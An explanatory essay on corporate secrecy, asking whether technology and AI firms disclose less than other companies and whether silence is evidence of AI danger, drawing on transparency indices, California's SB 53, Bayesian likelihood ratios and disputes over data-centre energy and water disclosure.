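# Are technology companies more secretive than other firms, and is secrecy a sign of danger in AI?

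## What is being claimed about secrecy, investment and danger?

Critics argue that large technology companies disclose less than firms in other industries. Some also treat the companies' silence about artificial intelligence (AI), or their investment in it, as a sign that AI is dangerous. Other observers draw the opposite conclusion from the same silence and spending. They reason that the companies know AI best and would not keep building it unless they had found it safe enough. Both sides infer what a company knows from what it discloses and spends, and people were debating that inference well before chatbots made AI familiar to the general public.

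In October 2014, a poster on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, asked whether Google and other big companies might know that AI was dangerous. The poster asked whether they might be working internally to prevent harm while showing no concern in public, so that governments and worried citizens wouldn't interfere. The poster wondered whether this was a conspiracy theory, but argued that even a selfish company should want to prevent an AI catastrophe.

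Another poster suggested a simpler explanation, that Google had looked into the matter, found no imminent danger, and was running its business accordingly. The poster added that no one could assume every competent person who examined the question would end up worried.

One participant objected by asking who had ever examined the question seriously and come away unworried, and could name only the economist Robin Hanson. The same participant acknowledged that people who look into a danger, find nothing and go back to work rarely write about it, so nobody can count them. The discussion then turned to special pleading, which means holding a rival theory to a standard that one's own theory escapes. Both theories assume that Google had studied the danger, so it would be unfair to count that assumption against only one of them. The defender of the simpler theory conceded that Google might not have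 considered the danger at all, but pointed out that this would equally refute the theory of hidden concern.

The thread contained three accounts of Google: it saw a danger and hid its concern, it looked for danger and saw none, or it never looked. Google would appear much the same to outsiders under all three, because it would say little.

### What people could see of Google in 2014

The posters had some reason to speculate. In January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a reported £400 million, and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board. The public learned of the board through a leak. Three years later, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said only that the board was internal and dealt with confidential matters, and that nothing major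 had yet come out of it.

Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what DeepMind could be "so worried about" that it had insisted on a board. They also acknowledged that such talk might be gossip filling an "information-vacuum", and that Google might just want a better search engine. On LessWrong, one participant in the January 2014 thread *Google may be trying to take over the world* suspected that the board would handle mundane matters such as keeping drug companies' money from biasing the answers to medical searches.

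Later accounts fit none of the three stories neatly, because Google's leaders disagreed. According to a biography by Walter Isaacson, summarised in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued with Elon Musk about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and Musk came away thinking him too "cavalier". A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Sundar Pichai, Page's successor, as focused on the nearer term. At DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman pressed hardest for the ethics board, but he said publicly in 2015 that talk of human extinction had become a distraction. His fellow co-founder Shane Legg had told an interviewer years earlier that AI was his number one risk for the century. One participant in the October thread had anticipated such disagreement, saying that "well aware" is not a precise term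 for a giant company.

Mallaby also describes a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans, which Mallaby says they then used "to double-cross" Hassabis as the rival laboratory OpenAI was being formed. After that, DeepMind had a commercial reason to keep the board's business private, regardless of how dangerous its members thought AI was.

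### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments of the 2014 kind tend to treat three claims as one. The first is that technology firms disclose less than other firms, which researchers can test by counting what firms publish. This could be true even of a harmless industry. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and similar rights, calls secrecy "a legitimate tool for businesses of all sizes". WIPO (2013) traces the practice back to craftsmen who kept their tricks of the trade inside small family shops. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, Hibbard (2015) warned that AI developed in secret leaves the public vulnerable, but accepted that Google had valid competitive reasons for keeping secrets.

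The claim that secrecy is a sign of danger applies to any industry. It could be true of drug, chemical and AI companies even if technology firms publish as much as other firms do. Technology firms could also be the most secretive in the economy without that secrecy being evidence about their products.

People have interpreted investment in AI both as a sign of danger and as a sign of safety. The January 2014 thread began with a poster who listed Google's purchases of robotics and AI companies and asked, half joking, whether anyone had had a polite word with Google "about not killing all humans by sheer accident". Another participant thought that buying AI start-ups and having their programmers work on smart cars might be a good way to stall dangerous AI. A third argued that the brightest people are the most likely to be concerned about a real risk, which would make the calm of Google's experts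 reassuring. None of these interpretations requires Google to be secretive. Even if a company published everything it knew, outsiders would still have to work out whether its spending reflected confidence in the product's safety or a willingness to bear the risk, perhaps because much of any harm would fall on others.

### Transparency, secrets and the AI frontier

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call transparency "a nebulous concept" in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In this report, it means how much outsiders can find out of what a company knows about its activities and products. A company that has never tested its product for some danger has no result to reveal. Its silence differs from that of a company withholding a bad result, though outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart.

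Disclosure is mandatory when the law requires a company to publish the information and voluntary when the company can choose whether to publish it. A company that omits mandatory information is breaking the law, but it may have many motives for leaving out information it is not required to publish.

According to WIPO's *Trade Secrets*, the law protects information as a trade secret if it is commercially valuable because it is secret, only a limited group knows it, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as signing confidentiality agreements with staff. A company can lose this protection by being careless, so even one with nothing to be ashamed of has a legal reason to stay quiet.

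A foundation model, such as those behind today's chatbots, is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. California defines both terms more strictly in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Under the Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. State officials must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, according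 to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The reviews are needed because a fixed threshold will soon stop identifying the most capable models.

The same law distinguishes a technology's power, meaning how much it can do, from its danger, meaning a serious chance that it will do harm. Public argument often merges the two. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a rough proxy for power, since models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. The Act addresses danger separately by defining a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

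A model can pass the computing threshold without posing a catastrophic risk. The legislators also noted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. In 2015, Suleyman expected AI to be hugely powerful but thought people would control it, as they control washing machines and tractors. Someone who shares that view can invest heavily in AI without contradiction. Their investment is evidence that they expect AI to be powerful, but little evidence that it is dangerous.

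### How far silence should move a suspicion

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The division matters because evidence supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it. To judge whether secrecy is a sign of danger, an outsider therefore needs to know how often safe firms keep quiet as well as how often dangerous ones do.

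Suppose that 90% of firms with a dangerous product stay silent about it, and that 60% of firms with a safe product stay silent as well. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Suppose also that an outsider starts with a 10% suspicion that a particular firm's product is dangerous, which means odds of 1 to 9. The rule for combining the two, in the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives, is

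prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of one in seven, about 14%. Counting firms gives the same result. Among 1,000 such firms, 100 have a dangerous product and 90 of those are silent, while 900 have a safe product and 540 of those are silent. Of the 630 silent firms, 90, or one in seven, have a dangerous product.

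These percentages are invented, but they show the error in concluding that a firm is probably dangerous because it keeps quiet and dangerous firms nearly always do. That reasoning takes account of the 90% of dangerous firms that keep quiet but leaves out the 60% of safe firms that also do. For silence to raise the probability of danger from 10% to 50%, the ratio between those two percentages would have to be 9, as it would be if only 10% of safe firms kept quiet.

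The claim that technology firms are habitually secretive also weakens the claim that secrecy is a sign of danger, because it implies that safe technology firms are secretive too. If the share of safe firms that stay silent is 85% rather than 60%, and nothing else changes, silence raises the 10% suspicion only to about 10.5%.

A likelihood ratio can also fall below 1, in which case the observation counts against the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences). In February 1942 the Californian politician Earl Warren testified at a congressional hearing about the supposed threat from Japanese-Americans, whom the government later interned. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Yudkowsky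 argues that a secret network of saboteurs might hold back for a while, but the absence of sabotage is still more likely if no network exists, so it should have made Warren less suspicious.

The theory that Google was hiding its concern has the same problem if anyone offers Google's outward calm as evidence for it. An unworried company has no worry to show, while a worried one might show it, so calm makes worry less likely, though only slightly if worried companies nearly always hide it. Adding the hiding to the theory would make it predict calm with certainty, but it would also make the theory more specific and therefore less probable before any evidence is considered.

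### What has changed since 2014

AI companies have largely stopped projecting calm about the technology's dangers. In April 2025 Fortune reported on a 145-page Google DeepMind paper that predicted AI with human-level skills by 2030 and warned of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". The same year, California's legislators found that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frontier AI frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. They also found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough, and their law, SB 53, required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish the frameworks.

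The Act applies to the scenario from the 2014 thread, because it forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that privately expected a catastrophe and publicly denied the risk would now be breaking Californian law. There is a separate dispute about whether the companies mean the warnings they do issue.

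AI developers who talk openly about danger are not open about everything else. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks but reveal least about training data, computing power and how people use the models. Even on risk, a company can give general warnings while saying little about a particular product. Less than two weeks after its story on the DeepMind paper, Fortune reported that Google had published a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

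SB 53 also allows some secrecy. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the Act exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The 2014 poster suspected Google of hiding a general fear of AI. Outsiders can now read about that fear on the companies' own websites, but they have more trouble finding out what the companies know about a particular model.

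## How is a company's transparency measured?

Researchers usually measure a company's transparency with an index. They draw up a fixed list of questions, answer them using the company's public information, and combine the answers into a score. Each question, called an indicator, has a rule for when a company earns the point.

Three indices are useful for judging technology firms. Transparency International's *Transparency in Corporate Reporting* (2014) covers what the world's 124 largest listed companies publish about preventing bribery, their subsidiaries and their finances abroad. The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) covers election spending by large American companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers AI developers, and Wan and colleagues compiled its 2025 edition.

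A company can do well on one index and badly on another. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, scored 97.1% on the CPA-Zicklin Index, while Google scored 41 out of 100 on the AI index. Anyone who calls a company secretive therefore needs to specify what it is secretive about.

### From questions to a score

Compiling an index starts with choosing the questions. Transparency International chose 26. Thirteen concern a company's programme against corruption, such as whether it bans facilitation payments, which are small bribes to speed up routine official business. Eight concern its holdings, such as whether it names all its subsidiaries and the countries where they operate. The other five concern the figures it gives for each foreign country, including revenue and income tax.

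The CPA-Zicklin Index has 24 indicators, which cover a company's payments to candidates, trade associations and other political groups, and who inside the company oversees them. Of the AI index's 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

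Transparency International's researchers then collect information from annual reports, stock exchange filings and other public documents. The Center for Political Accountability looks only at a company's own website, so a company gets no credit for a payment that appears in a government database but not on its site. Wan and colleagues asked 23 AI developers to write reports answering all 100 questions. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from websites, technical papers and regulatory filings.

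For those six, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. The team combined the two sets of findings, but the results suggest that human searchers working alone can record information as undisclosed when the company has published it in an obscure place.

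Transparency International and the Center for Political Accountability both give partial credit for partial disclosure, while a developer on the AI index earns either a full point or nothing for each indicator. Two members of Wan's team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. That level of agreement shows that the rules are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way, but not that they measure transparency well.

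Companies can then respond to their draft scores. Of the 124 companies Transparency International assessed, 84 reviewed their data. The AI developers clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average. Some of that rise came from correcting errors, but a company can also gain a point by publishing something new at this stage.

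### How the weights can change the ranking

To combine the answers, Transparency International gives each company a percentage in each of the three categories, takes the plain average, and reports it on a scale from 0 to 10. The categories count equally but contain different numbers of questions, so some questions affect the score more than others. Each of the 13 anti-corruption questions is worth about 2.6% of the total, while each of the five questions about figures abroad is worth about 6.7%.

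Alder and Birch are fictional firms. Alder publishes an excellent anti-corruption programme but reveals little about its corporate structure. Birch's disclosure is more even across the two areas.

| | Anti-corruption (13 questions) | Holdings (8) | Figures abroad (5) | All questions equal (26) | All categories equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 (92%) | 2 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 14 (54%) | 39% |
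| Birch | 6 (46%) | 5 (63%) | 1 (20%) | 12 (46%) | 43% |

Birch ranks as more transparent than Alder if each category has equal weight, but the order reverses if each question does, even though what each firm has published stays the same.

The weighting of questions can also change which of two real companies ranks higher. In Transparency International's ranking, the French bank BNP Paribas scored 4.2 and Microsoft 3.5. If all 26 questions counted equally, Microsoft would score slightly higher, with about 50% to the bank's 48%. Small differences between companies on an index like this don't mean much unless they remain when the weights change.

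The Center for Political Accountability publishes the weight it gives each indicator. Most are worth 2 points, but a company can earn 6 for some, such as disclosing its payments to trade associations or publishing a detailed policy on political spending. One indicator carries no points, and the rest add up to 70.

The AI index gives each indicator one point, which is also a choice about weights. Wan and colleagues included twelve indicators on how a developer acquires its training data and five on the model's risks. A developer earns the same one point for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing an evaluation of its model's risks at release. Equal weights may suit a general measure of transparency, but a reader mainly worried about danger would want different ones.

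### What a point proves

Companies earn points for publishing information, but Transparency International did not check whether that information was accurate or complete. A company with an impressive anti-corruption policy that nobody follows could therefore earn full marks. In its defence, Transparency International cites a Harvard Business School study that found that companies' reports of their anti-corruption efforts reflect real efforts on average. This is some reason to trust the scores of large groups of companies, but less reason to trust any one company's score.

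On the CPA-Zicklin Index, a company also gets full marks on questions that don't apply to it. If it publicly bans some kind of political spending, it has none to report, and the Center for Political Accountability treats the ban as equal to itemised disclosure. The shoe company Deckers Outdoor scored 90% in 2025, although 15 of the 24 indicators did not apply to it. The index therefore partly measures whether companies abstain from political spending, though the rule is defensible because a public ban tells outsiders what a company's policy is.

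The index also measures more than disclosure. Only 30 of its 70 points are for itemising payments or banning them. A company could in principle earn 32 points, or 46%, for its policies, its board committees and an easily found web page, without itemising any payments.

The AI index takes the opposite approach to questions that don't apply. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), several companies asked for some indicators to be marked "Not Applicable" to their business, but the yes-or-no scoring didn't allow this. The 2025 edition is more flexible in one respect, because a developer can now earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, and naming the company that has it.

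A zero can be even harder to interpret than a point, because a developer gets a zero whether it has never measured its water use, keeps the figure secret or openly refuses to answer. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. It got the same score on these as if it had ignored the questions, although outsiders learned more about its position.

Some low scores also reflect the law in a company's home country. Germany and India require companies to disclose all their subsidiaries, while American regulators require only the material ones, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. Transparency International says this partly explains why American companies scored poorly on disclosing their holdings. An index that combines mandatory and voluntary disclosure can't show how much a company would disclose by choice.

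### Companies that work with the scorers

Companies that deal with the people who produce an index tend to score higher on it. The Center for Political Accountability works with shareholders who press companies to disclose their political spending. In 2025, the 156 companies that had received a shareholder resolution and reached an agreement averaged 79.0% on the center's index. Those that had received a resolution without reaching an agreement averaged 65.1%, and those with no history of engagement averaged 47.1%.

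Larger companies generally score higher, and the companies with agreements were worth more than twice as much on average as those with no engagement. The Center reports that the link between engagement and higher scores holds after accounting for size. Still, the agreements commit companies to the Center's own model of disclosure, and the index then scores them against much the same model. Scores can also change quickly. The discount retailer Dollar Tree's score rose from 2.9% to 82.9% in a year. A company probably can't change its general attitude to openness that fast, although it can rewrite its policies and web pages.

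The AI index has a similar pattern. Reports that developers wrote themselves scored about twice as high on average as those that Wan and colleagues compiled for them. This may be because developers can reveal facts that outsiders could not have found. Developers that refuse to write reports may also be less open anyway.

The team tried to separate these explanations by looking at six indicators that depend on something a developer must already have made public, such as its terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to these. The developers that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of 6 against 3.5 for those that didn't. So there seems to be a real difference in openness, but it is much smaller than the overall scores suggest.

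Seven other developers, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part and received no score. If companies with more to hide are more likely to decline, the index's average overstates how open the industry is.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched the project, warned that developers might raise their scores without becoming more transparent, and that some people would misread the index as a measure of how responsible a company is. Both warnings also apply to the other two indices. The compilers may have their own interests. The oil company Eni, which came top of Transparency International's ranking, gave money to the organisation's secretariat in 2014. Transparency International discloses this beneath the ranking, and anyone can recalculate the totals from the category scores it published.

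### Comparing one year with another

An index can show whether companies are becoming more open only if the questions and the companies stay roughly the same. In 2025, Wan and colleagues kept 9 of the AI index's 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new indicators and made the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

The compilers also made some indicators stricter. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledged that they had set a low bar on many indicators, so some scores may have been higher than the companies' documents deserved. Developers could earn a point by clearly describing several things their model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained the model to have.

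The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the questions and the list of companies both changed, so the drop isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy. Comparing only the nine companies that appeared in both years removes the effect of the changed list, and seven of them scored lower, but the questions still differed. The best evidence comes from the questions that stayed the same. For example, OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that Microsoft Azure provided its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider.

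The Center for Political Accountability handles this better. It announces changes to its indicators a year in advance and separately tracks the 318 companies that have stayed in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies, since 2015. Their average score rose from 43.2% to 70.5% over the decade. The average for the whole list rose only from 39.8% to 60.4%, so it understates how much the long-standing members changed.

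### Signs of secrecy in company filings

Accounting researchers often look for signs of secrecy in documents that companies have to file, instead of using questionnaires. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, built two measures of how much firms rely on trade secrets. One uses what firms disclose in their 10-Ks, the annual reports that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The other uses the outcomes of later lawsuits.

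These measures miss different things. A measure based on annual reports would miss a company that relies on trade secrets without mentioning them. Lawsuits may expose such a company, but only if a dispute reaches court. Glaeser also found that firms which came to rely more on trade secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but voluntarily disclosed more of other kinds. An index that covers both kinds could show no change, because the gains would offset the losses.

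Redactions are more direct evidence of withholding. American listed companies have to file their important contracts, but they can ask to black out parts of them. *Redact When Competitors Act* (Tian and Yu, 2018) describes the process at the time. A company filed the redacted contract on the SEC's public database and sent the SEC a complete copy with the sensitive parts marked and its reasons for hiding them. It was not allowed to hide anything material to investors. The SEC could approve the request, approve it with changes or refuse it, and an approval lasted at most ten years.

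A redacted passage, unlike a zero on a transparency index, shows that a company has information and is withholding it. Redactions in new contracts are also dated, so researchers can check what the company's rivals were doing at the time.

Companies almost always justify redactions by arguing that disclosure would hurt their competitive position. Tian and Yu checked 100 randomly chosen cases, and all relied on the legal exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. They conclude that redactions are a good measure of proprietary costs, the losses a company suffers when rivals use what it discloses. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would also have had a reason to make this argument. SEC staff could see the full text, which should have limited such abuse.

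A bigger problem for judging danger is that these redactions appear only in contracts. A company that published its contracts in full would count as open on this measure even if it kept an alarming safety test to itself.

### Private disclosure and unusable disclosure

All three indices count only public information. A developer that gives a regulator a detailed risk assessment but publishes none of it scores no better than one that never assessed the risk. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, found in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that AI developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. For example, large developers send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53.

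For Partnership on AI's own study, two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how well 13 developers document the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Like the compilers of the indices, they could assess only the public record, not what developers had told regulators in confidence.

A company with a low public transparency score may be under closer supervision than it appears, because a regulator who has seen its risk assessment may be able to act on it. Everyone else still has to trust that the regulator received the right information and understood it.

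Published information can also be useless to the people who need it. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that different readers need different information. An AI system's results on technical tests may help researchers and customers, but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on a regular schedule and in standard formats, so that readers can compare them. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so neither is disinterested. But their point exposes a gap in the three indices, none of which measures whether readers can understand or act on what a company has published.

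The AI index comes closest, at least for researchers. Since 2025, a developer has earned the point for a reproducible risk evaluation only if it publishes the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat it. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM, of the 13 companies, did so.

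## Do technology firms disclose less than firms in other industries?

Whether technology firms disclose less than other firms depends on the kind of information. Researchers have compared technology directly with other industries on a few subjects, mainly corporate structure, anti-bribery measures, and political spending. On others, such as data centres' energy and water use, most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and journalism about technology firms alone. Disclosure laws also vary by industry and country, so a gap between industries doesn't necessarily mean that the companies in one of them prefer secrecy.

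### Subsidiaries and bribery

Transparency International's 2014 study ranked ten industries by organisational transparency, meaning what companies publish about their subsidiaries and other holdings. Technology came last, at 24%. Transparency International discussed the industry under the heading "Tech companies disappoint" in its press release, *Global companies silent on local impact, transparency report shows*.

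However, American companies of all kinds also averaged 24%, and most of the technology firms were American. The table below shows how the ranking changes when it includes only American companies. The right-hand column averages the scores that Transparency International published for each company.

| Industry | All companies (number) | American companies only (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 61% (4) | none |
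| Basic materials | 60% (8) | none |
| Oil and gas | 48% (19) | 33% (4) |
| Telecommunications | 45% (7) | 31% (1) |
| Consumer goods | 39% (18) | 21% (5) |
| Financials | 36% (31) | 25% (8) |
| Industrials | 31% (6) | 19% (4) |
| Health care | 31% (13) | 27% (6) |
| Consumer services | 26% (6) | 26% (6) |
| Technology | 24% (12) | 20% (10) |

The two industries at the top included no American companies, and all four utilities were European. Among American companies alone, technology ranked second from last, above industrials. Its gap with oil and gas was 13 points rather than 24, and its gap with financial firms was 5 rather than 12.

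The ten American technology firms averaged about 20% and the other 34 American companies about 26%. The category has eight questions, so the difference is just under half a question per company.

Germany requires companies to list all their subsidiaries, not just the material ones, so the German software company SAP helps separate the effect of the law from that of the industry. SAP scored 63%, twice as high as the top-scoring American technology firms, Intel and AT&T (which the study classed as a technology firm). SAP's home country seems to have affected its score much more than its industry did, although the other seven German companies all scored at least 75%.

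American law allowed companies to disclose more, and 11 of the 44 American companies published a full list of subsidiaries. Others had begun to publish less, which the law also allowed. Transparency International cites a Wall Street Journal report that American multinationals were interpreting "material" more narrowly than before. Oracle reportedly disclosed 400 subsidiaries in 2010 and eight in 2012. Google listed 100 in 2009 and two in 2012, both in Ireland.

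Transparency International also singled out Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM for not publishing a full list of the countries where their subsidiaries operate. This is weak evidence that technology firms are unusually secretive, because only 26 of the 124 companies earned any credit on that question. The organization also noted that the four scored below three out of ten overall. Eight other American companies did too, including Goldman Sachs, Johnson & Johnson and Walt Disney.

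Technology firms disclosed slightly more than average about their measures against bribery. The 12 technology firms averaged 75%, compared with 70% for all companies and 58% for financial firms. Hewlett-Packard scored 96% and Microsoft 92%, while Google scored 54%. Amazon, which the study classed as consumer services, scored 35%. According to Transparency International, neither Amazon nor Apple said whether it trained its staff to avoid corruption.

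Technology and finance score about the same when all the categories are combined. Technology firms averaged 3.4 out of ten and financial firms 3.3, against 3.8 for the whole group. Finance also came last in the 2012 edition, averaging 4.2 in a survey of 105 companies. Mitchell (2012), in *Which businesses are the least transparent?*, noted that Chinese banks had lowered that average, but that the other financial companies were below average too. Technology firms also scored poorly that year, with Apple at 3.2 and Amazon at 2.8.

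Transparency International collected the data for the later edition in 2013, before today's AI industry existed, so the results are weak evidence of how the same companies behave now.

### Political spending

More recent figures come from the Center for Political Accountability's index of what large American companies disclose about their election spending. Nearly all the companies in it face similar national rules, and they earn points mostly for disclosing more than those rules require, so the index is a better test of what companies choose to reveal. The table gives the average scores for eight of the eleven sectors.

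| Sector | 2015 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 45.1% | 86.8% | +41.7 |
| Consumer staples | 47.1% | 73.2% | +26.1 |
| Energy | 45.1% | 69.5% | +24.4 |
| Financials | 46.2% | 62.5% | +16.3 |
| Information technology | 35.4% | 54.4% | +19.0 |
| Consumer discretionary | 30.6% | 54.2% | +23.6 |
| Industrials | 38.3% | 51.4% | +13.1 |
| Real estate | 14.2% | 45.1% | +30.9 |
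| All companies | 39.8% | 60.4% | +20.6 |

Information technology scored below average in both years, but three sectors scored lower in 2025. Technology companies disclosed much more than they had a decade earlier, but other companies improved slightly faster, so technology's gap with the overall average grew from 4.4 points to 6.0.

Companies new to the index may account for some of the gap. Its long-standing members averaged 70.5% in 2025, which implies an average of about 42% for the rest. Information technology grew from 66 companies to 83, the largest increase of any sector, so it probably has many newcomers. Sector averages for the long-standing members alone would show how much this matters, but the Center does not publish them.

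Disclosure of political spending varies far more within the technology industry than between it and other sectors, so knowing that a company is in technology doesn't help much in predicting how it reports. Alphabet earned almost full marks in 2025, while the data-analysis company Palantir scored zero for the second year running. Outside technology, Berkshire Hathaway and the furniture retailer Williams-Sonoma also scored zero in both years. Two technology companies, Workday and Micron, were among only four companies in the index whose scores rose by at least 50 points in a year.

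### Energy and water in data centres

Technology firms have resisted disclosure more directly over data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed about 550 million gallons of water, nearly 40% of the city's annual use. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, some data centres use up to a quarter of the local water supply, but incomplete government records and inconsistent voluntary reporting make it hard to assess the industry's overall impact.

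In 2023 the European Union (EU) revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to require data-centre operators to report their energy use, water consumption and other figures. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the drafting of the reporting rules. In December 2023 the European Commission circulated a draft under which it would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article, which would classify all information about individual data centres as confidential and exempt it from freedom of information requests. The Commission's final text, published that March, included the article almost word for word.

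AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows Microsoft's wording alongside the Commission's. A Commission spokeswoman denied copying, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). An EU official told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission had analysed the comments it received and adopted a text reflecting them, as it usually does. Microsoft told them that it supported greater transparency about data centres "while protecting confidential business information".

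Sources close to the Commission also attributed the clause to a concern that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each data centre's figures. Only 36% of eligible data centres had reported even with the promise of confidentiality, which suggests that operators are reluctant and that secrecy does little to secure their cooperation. The Commission considered only 80% of the data it received to be accurate and reliable.

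Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, argued that authorities should decide case by case which figures deserve protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The clause restricts what the Commission and national governments may release, but an operator can still publish its own figures. The Commission also plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, based on a few measures.

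In the United States, some disputes are about whether a data centre's electricity demand is a trade secret. Midwest Environmental Advocates, a non-profit law firm, asked Wisconsin's utility regulator for the expected demand of two planned data centres, according to its account in WisPolitics, *Complaint Filed after Public Service Commission Denies Records Request, Claims Confidentiality*. The regulator released a document showing a request for a 1,300-megawatt connection for a site linked to OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage. It withheld the figure for Meta's site in Beaver Dam, calling it a trade secret and arguing that secrecy served the public interest. The law firm sued, arguing that energy data is not a trade secret (Schulz, 2025, *Group sues PSC over Meta data center energy records*).

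Because the regulator released one figure, it is hard to argue that electricity demand is always a trade secret. Meta might still have a better case than the other developers, for example if rivals could use its figure to estimate how much computing power it was adding. The regulator would then need to explain what made Beaver Dam different.

Midwest Environmental Advocates sued the city of Racine for failing to respond to a request for the projected water use of a Microsoft data centre. The city released the information two days later. The quick release suggests that the city had no strong reason for the delay, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had asked for the delay.

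### Secrecy agreements with local governments

Residents may not know who is planning a data centre, because companies often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to discuss the project. Midwest Environmental Advocates cites research in Virginia that found that at least 80% of local governments dealing with data-centre proposals had such agreements. Wisconsin Watch reported that officials in Beaver Dam had taken steps to hide Meta's billion-dollar project. In central Louisiana, a beekeeper living a few miles from a 300-acre site asked why there was so little information about it, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

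Companies in other industries also benefit from these non-disclosure agreements. Type Investigations (2026) found that Louisiana's economic development agency uses its own standard agreement to bring officials into early negotiations over business projects. Susan Bourgeois, who runs the agency, called non-disclosure agreements "fundamental" to its work. For larger projects, companies often add their own agreements. Meta required everyone involved in negotiating its Hyperion data centre to sign one before taking part. Some of the secrecy around data centres therefore comes from the way American states compete for investment, and a car factory might receive similar treatment.

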